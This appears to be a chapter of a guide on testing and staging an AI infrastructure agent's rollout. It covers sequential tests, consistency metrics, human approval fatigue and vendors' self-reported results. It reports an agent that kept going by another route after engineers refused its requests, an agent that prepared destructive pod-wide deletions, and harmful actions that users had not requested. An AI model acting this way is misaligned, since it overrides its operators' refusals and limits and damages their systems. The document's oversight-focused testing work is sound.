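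Any change to the model, the prompt or a tool, including one made to fix a failure, restarts the count of test runs. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that confidence returns only after long operation without trouble. For example, a line added to the prompt after one wrong restart can affect how the agent handles storage volumes. The model may also change without any action by the shop. Gao and colleagues excluded services that choose the underlying model because they can switch models without notice. The shop should keep the model version fixed and record it with every run.

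After each edit, the team can keep the earlier results as prior evidence, rerun the dangerous incidents in full, and check the rest for a drop in performance. Repeating every test run each time would make updates almost impossible.

### Detecting a drop with fewer runs

Suppose the old version of an agent succeeded in 90 percent of runs, and the team wants to detect an update that lowers this to 80 percent. If the team accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the drop, a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. Bhardwaj arrives at a similar figure and calculates that a team with 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 a run, would pay $25,000 to $75,000 to check one update.

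A sequential test looks at the result after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best-known version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- A success adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118.
- A failure adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = +0.693.
- At +2.890, which is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), the tester stops and rejects the update.
- At −2.251, which is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95), the tester stops and accepts it.

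If the first 20 runs all succeed, the score is −2.36 and the update passes. If six of the first 16 fail, the score is +2.98 and the tester rejects the update. The test takes about 55 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90 or 80 percent. If the true rate is 85 percent, the test can take much longer, so the tester needs a maximum number of runs and a third verdict, "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj also uses. He expects sequential tests to save about half the runs, in line with this calculation, but reports a saving of 78 percent in his experiments.

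The tester has to fix the two stopping points before the first run. Checking an ordinary test after every run and stopping when the result looks good would push the error rates far above the stated 5 and 10 percent. The calculation also treats the old 90 percent as exact. If that figure was estimated from 50 runs, the comparison needs more runs.

Running both versions on the same incidents also saves runs, because differences in difficulty between incidents cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 104 banking support tasks. The two success rates, 47.9 and 62.4 percent, had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the standard error of the difference was only 1.2 points. The observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of these declines may be due to chance. An update can raise the average and still make the agent worse at the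 one incident that threatens the orders, so the shop should check the results for each task before releasing an update.

None of this detects rare harm. A test of 55 runs would almost certainly miss a rise in wrongful deletions from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 1,000. The shop can at least reject an update after a single forbidden action, regardless of the running score.

### Consistency apart from average success

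Several recent studies measure how much an agent's behavior varies between runs, separately from how often it succeeds. (Gupta's ReliabilityBench, from 2025, had already combined repeated runs with reworded requests and faulty tools.) The broadest is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task. For a task with an observed success rate of *p̂*, they define outcome consistency as

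$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

and average it over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on the task, and so does one that fails five times. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, including the newest. An overall score that also covers robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own failures rose only a little over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose much faster. The score improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

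The agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they took. For infrastructure, the order can determine whether a run is safe, as when an agent must save a service's logs before restarting it.

Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero where they could, so the variation came from other sources, such as how the provider's servers group requests. Agents running at normal settings may vary more. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, included no infrastructure tasks, and finished before the strongest models of late 2026 appeared. They also left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average.

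*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, shows how much these measures can differ. GLM-5.3-Flash got everything right in at least one of three attempts on 54 percent of 48 tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31 percent. It failed every attempt on another 18 tasks, so its pass^3 and best-of-3 there were both zero, but its outcome consistency would be perfect by the formula of Rabanser and colleagues.

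*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests the auditing of medical records, therefore counts cases where every run gives the right answer separately from cases where every run gives the same wrong one. The shop can do the same with its full-disk incident. An agent that deletes the orders volume in all five runs is completely consistent, so the tester needs the second count to see that it is consistently wrong.

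## Moving from the test environment to live systems

An agent can pass every run on a test cluster without ever having worked with the shop's real traffic, data and engineers. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025) reports that better models and prompts raised the scores of Microsoft's agent in offline tests, but that these gains did not translate into reliability. The shop therefore needs evidence from its live system, and it has to collect it without giving the agent more authority than the earlier results support.

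### Six stages

The table shows one way to do this. The numbers are for the invented shop, which has 50 incidents a day.

| Stage | Enter when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past incidents | All harness tests pass, and no run on the test cluster broke an invariant | The agent requests one forbidden change |
| 2. Shadow operation: the agent proposes, engineers act | 300 replayed incidents contained no forbidden request | One proposal would have broken an invariant |
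| 3. Dry runs: the system checks commands without carrying them out | 1,400 shadow incidents contained no such proposal and included at least 20 of each type the agent will handle | One command goes out as a real change |
| 4. Approved actions: reversible ones, on three of the ten services | The cluster accepted at least 98% of 500 dry runs | One action breaks an invariant, or approvers miss more than 2 of 20 planted bad requests |
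| 5. Fault exercises in production | 300 approved actions broke no invariant, and 20 trial undos worked | More than 1% of payments fail for 60 seconds |
| 6. Acting without approval, one tool at a time | 20 exercises broke no invariant, and the agent made 1,000 acceptable requests for that tool | One action breaks an invariant, or engineers undo 3 of any 100 actions |

After a stop, the agent goes back one stage, the team fixes the cause, and the count starts again. A new model version goes back to the replay stage.

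### Replay

Replay uses snapshots of the shop's past incidents. Engineers already know what caused them and which repair worked, so they can judge the agent's first request. AWS's *Evaluating AI operations agents against your real support case data* also recommends testing on a team's own cases instead of relying on a vendor's demonstration, although its figures are illustrative.

A team that tests an agent on past incidents has to save the monitoring data early, because monitoring systems delete old data. Datadog, a monitoring company, first tried rerunning its agent's investigations on live data. Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, writes that the environments changed in the meantime and that nobody could repeat an investigation once its data had expired. The team also has to restore the agent's notes to their state before the incident,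 because otherwise the agent may find the answer in its own record of the repair.

Replay has the same limits as other snapshots, and it can't show how the agent handles an incident unlike any in the archive.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives live alerts and proposes actions, but only people carry them out. AWS puts shadow tests at the top of its testing pyramid because they expose problems that a practice environment can't reproduce. The main cost is a second set of model calls.

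Engineers should not see the agent's proposals until they have acted. If they read a proposal first, they may follow it, and the results will overstate how often the agent and the engineers independently agree.

Even genuine agreement between the agent and the engineers does not show that the agent's action would have worked. Suppose they choose the same action in 80 of 100 incidents, and it works in 70 of those 80. In the other 20 incidents, nobody knows whether the agent's action would have worked, so its success rate could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. Even this range assumes that the actions they agreed on would have had the same effect if the agent had taken them a few minutes earlier or later than the engineers did. An agent can also score well on agreement by copying the engineers' bad habits, such as restarting a leaking service every night instead of fixing the leak.

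When the agent proposes a different repair from the one the engineers made, the tester can reduce the uncertainty about which is better by recreating the problem on the test cluster and trying both. But shadow operation can't show what the agent would do after its own mistake, because the agent always sees the live system as the engineers left it.

A trial may also fall in a quiet period. If the organization has one serious incident a month on average, a four-week trial has about a 40 percent chance of containing none. The entry conditions are therefore based on the number of incidents of each type rather than the number of weeks.

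### Dry runs

A dry run sends the real system a command marked to be checked but not carried out. Kubernetes, for example, can run a request through its permission and format checks, then return the settings it would have saved. This catches misspelled service names, missing permissions and outdated commands. Shadow operation may miss these errors because it never sends the agent's proposals to the real system.

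It does not show what happens after the system accepts the command:

- A deployment with a misspelled image name passes, because Kubernetes looks for the image only when it starts the pod.
- Scaling the checkout to zero passes, since zero is a valid number.
- A rollback passes even if the older version can't read the newest orders.

A dry run is even less informative for delete_volume. On Amazon's EC2, which rents out servers and disks, a dry run of a volume deletion checks only whether the caller has permission, so it would return the same result for an empty volume as for the one with the orders.

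Dry runs can also change the live system by accident. Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real command, so if the dry-run flag is missing, the command takes effect. The harness should add the flag itself, and a rule on the cluster should reject any request from the agent's account that lacks it.

### Approved actions on a small part of the system

In stage 4, the agent changes the live system for the first time. Its credentials cover one namespace with three services, none of which handles orders. It can restart, scale or roll back these services after an engineer approves. An action counts as clean only if the service is still healthy a day later, after the evening's traffic.

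The small scope limits the damage but also hides some faults. In an earlier example, ten extra checkout pods used up the database's connections, but ten extra pods of a minor service may never do so.

The shop should count an agent's harmful request as a failure even if an engineer refuses it, just as it should when a test system blocks one. Otherwise, an agent that makes harmful requests could get a perfect record because engineers refused them all.

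### Do approvers notice a bad request?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

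An automatic check that uses a model to block risky actions stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5 percent. Adding human review to the automatic check therefore helped even less than people's overall record would suggest.

Anthropic sells the product that includes the automatic check and published these results to justify making the check the default. The testers were also working on someone else's code with nothing real at stake, so engineers responsible for a live shop might read more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

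*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in actual work, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, which suggests that they were checking less. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals.

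*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

### What the approver sees

Approvers get tired, and many of the requests they receive also lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects.

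*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests in office tasks such as sending files.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
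| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who were shown more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. Even with the best version, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all the requests they saw were unsafe. An engineer at the shop might see one unsafe request in several hundred and would have less reason to expect it.

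A request to restart the shop's product catalog should show that the service is healthy and that the restart will take it down for three minutes. The harness should look up these facts itself.

The shop can also test its approvers as Anthropic did. Every few days, the harness inserts a bad request, which it discards even if the engineer approves it. If the engineers approve more than two of 20 such requests, the shop has to stop treating approval as a safeguard. Given Anthropic's result, many teams would probably fail this test at first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and watching for earlier signs of fatigue, such as review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same. Sending engineers fewer requests should also help. The shop could stop requiring approval for actions that can do little harm, once the agent has qualified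 to take them without it.

Tests should also cover what the agent does after someone refuses its request. One engineer told Salerno and colleagues that after he had refused several requests, Codex stopped asking but carried on by another route. The tester should deny a restart and then check whether the agent gets the same effect by scaling the service to zero and back.

### Fault exercises in production

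In a planned fault exercise, engineers break part of the live system on purpose and stand ready to step in. Netflix made the idea famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off production servers at random during working hours. These exercises test the agent on hard incidents that don't occur in quiet weeks, with real traffic and real permissions.

The shop might run one as follows:

1. The team chooses a fault that the agent has already repaired on the test cluster, and confirms that one command removes it.
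2. On a weekday morning, with two engineers watching, the injector breaks one service for 5 percent of customers.
3. The agent receives the ordinary alert, without a notice that this is an exercise. In the first exercises it still needs approval to act.
4. If more than 1 percent of all payments fail for 60 seconds, the injector removes the fault, the harness blocks the agent, and the engineers take over.
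5. Otherwise, the exercise ends when the service has been healthy for 30 minutes, and the team compares the system with its state beforehand.

A failure can continue after the fault that caused it is removed, as happens in a retry storm. The team should therefore leave out faults that put heavy load on shared services, and anything that could damage orders, so the exercises are mildest where the shop most needs evidence. They also take place during the day with experts present, so they provide little evidence of how the agent and one tired engineer would cope at 3 a.m.

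### Which tools can act alone

Huo and colleagues advise organizations to decide which of an agent's decisions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards, and which need none. An organization can decide this separately for each tool.

An agent that asks to restart a service ten times a day can collect 1,000 acceptable requests in 100 days. By the 3/*n* rule, at most about 3 in 1,000 of its restarts would be harmful, or about 11 a year. The owners might accept this, since each harmful restart causes a few minutes of downtime. If they do, the agent restarts services by itself from then on, and an engineer reviews a random sample the next morning.

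By the same calculation, reaching 1,000 delete_volume requests would take almost 28 years if the shop needs three deletions a month. Even then, the evidence would not rule out one wrongful deletion about every nine years. A new model version would also restart the count long before the 28 years were up.

The shop can run more deletions on a test cluster, but the volumes there don't contain the unexpected data that accumulates on live ones. It also can't undo a mistaken deletion on a live system and learn from it, as it can with a restart. So delete_volume stays at the approval stage permanently, and there are good reasons not to let it reach even that stage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23.4 percent of respondents said they would never let an agent delete anything.

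Approval alone is too weak for this tool. If engineers caught wrongful deletions as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about 86 of every 100 would go through. Deletion requests would be rare, which would limit fatigue, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The shop therefore also needs the backup that the agent can't delete and the week's delay before the volume is erased.

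### How vendors evaluate their agents

The companies that sell infrastructure agents describe some of these stages in their engineering blogs. All the results below are self-reported.

AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* describes testing the company's DevOps Agent by installing realistic applications and breaking them. In one example, a code change removes the permission to write to storage deep in a chain of services. A model then compares the agent's diagnosis with the true cause. Members of the agent's team also take turns reading samples of its real investigations at Amazon teams that adopted it early. The post gives no overall pass rate, and its example scores are easy to misread. It uses pass^k for the share of attempts that passed, so one success in three scores 0.33. Under the usual definition, which requires every attempt to pass, the score would be zero.

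Microsoft asks on-call engineers whether the agent's investigation addressed the actual cause of an incident. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) reports that, for new kinds of incident, the share of investigations that did so rose from 45 to 75 percent after the agent gained a file-based workspace that included source code. It also reports that the agent's best earlier scores came from incident types for which engineers had already written queries and response plans, so those scores partly measured the engineers' preparation.

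According to the same post, engineers could review only 50 investigations a week while the agent handled 10,000. If one investigation in 1,000 did harm, ten a week would be harmful, and a random weekly sample of 50 would include one about every 20 weeks. Microsoft's engineers read low-scoring investigations instead of a random sample, so they could take longer to find a harmful repair that had a good score. The team responded by having the agent investigate its own errors, which increases the number of checks but adds no independent judgment.

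Datadog turns real incidents into recorded test cases for its agent, Bits AI. Barton reports that the first recordings contained only data related to the cause, which made the agent look better than it was. Adding unrelated services and errors reduced the pass rate by roughly 11 percent, but he doesn't give the pass rate. Bits helps write the correct answers for its own tests, using customers' feedback, and people check the answers with low confidence scores. A mistake that the agent makes confidently could therefore end up in the answer key, although Datadog compared such answers with human judgments.

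| Agent | Self-reported result | Sample size | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | No overall result | Not given | Not given |
| Azure SRE Agent | 75% of investigations of new kinds of incident addressed the cause | Not given | Not given |
| Azure SRE Agent | 89% of one team's responses to its diagnoses were positive | Not given | Not given |
| Azure SRE Agent | It handled more than 35,000 incidents in nine months | 35,000+ | Not given |
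| Bits AI | It shortens incidents by "up to 95%" | Not given | Not given |

The second and third Microsoft results come from *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (Shamir_AbdulAziz, 2026). Shamir_AbdulAziz also claims that one group cut its average time to end an incident from 40.5 hours to three minutes, but doesn't say whether the two averages cover similar incidents. The Bits AI figure comes from *How we built an AI SRE agent* (Shan and Ratchford). In *Datadog launches Bits AI SRE Agent to speed up IT incident fixes*, Mitchell (2025) reports that Datadog had tested the agent in more than 2,000 customer environments by December 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many of the agent's results were checked.

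None of these accounts includes how often the agent made things worse. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have done so in 35 of Microsoft's 35,000 incidents, and the published figures would not show it. Anthropic has reported harmful actions by its coding agent, but as a share of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so the figures don't give the rate in ordinary use. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check.

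### From a near miss to a permanent test

A regression test checks that a fixed fault does not return. Near misses are as useful for writing these tests as incidents that caused damage. Anthropic describes a near miss in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and prepared deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

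Suppose the shop's search service fails during stage 4, and the agent asks to restart the product catalog, which is healthy and takes three minutes to start. An engineer refuses. The team then turns the event into a test:

1. The same day, it saves the metrics, logs, settings, prompt, model version and the agent's full record. Datadog had to throw out so many early recordings for being too narrow that its collection shrank by 35 percent.
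2. An engineer writes down the correct result, which is that search works again and the catalog never goes down.
3. A developer adds a rule that the harness refuses to restart a healthy service with a slow start. A scripted request tests the rule in milliseconds.
4. The tester rebuilds the incident on the test cluster, including unrelated errors, and runs the unchanged agent 20 times with the new rule off. It asks for the wrong restart in six runs, so the test can reproduce the fault.
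5. The team corrects the prompt and repeats the runs. An agent that still failed 30 percent of the time would pass nine runs in a row with a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4 percent. Nine clean runs are therefore the minimum, and 20 are safer because the 30 percent is itself an estimate.
6. The tester repeats the incident with other services and names. AWS warns that developers tend to adjust a prompt until one or two failing cases pass, without checking the effect on others.

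The scripted test then runs after every code change, and the live one after every change to the model, prompt or tools. Datadog also runs its whole collection every week, because testing a change on only some cases can miss the harm it does in others. In one early change, the developers gave Bits the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. This helped in the cases they had tried, but it also brought in irrelevant data and made other investigations worse.

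Tests made this way cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. Datadog's tests depend largely on customers' feedback, and a customer whose service recovered may never learn that the agent also restarted a healthy database. The shop should therefore pick 20 successful runs at random each week, compare their logs with the written conditions, and turn every violation into a test.
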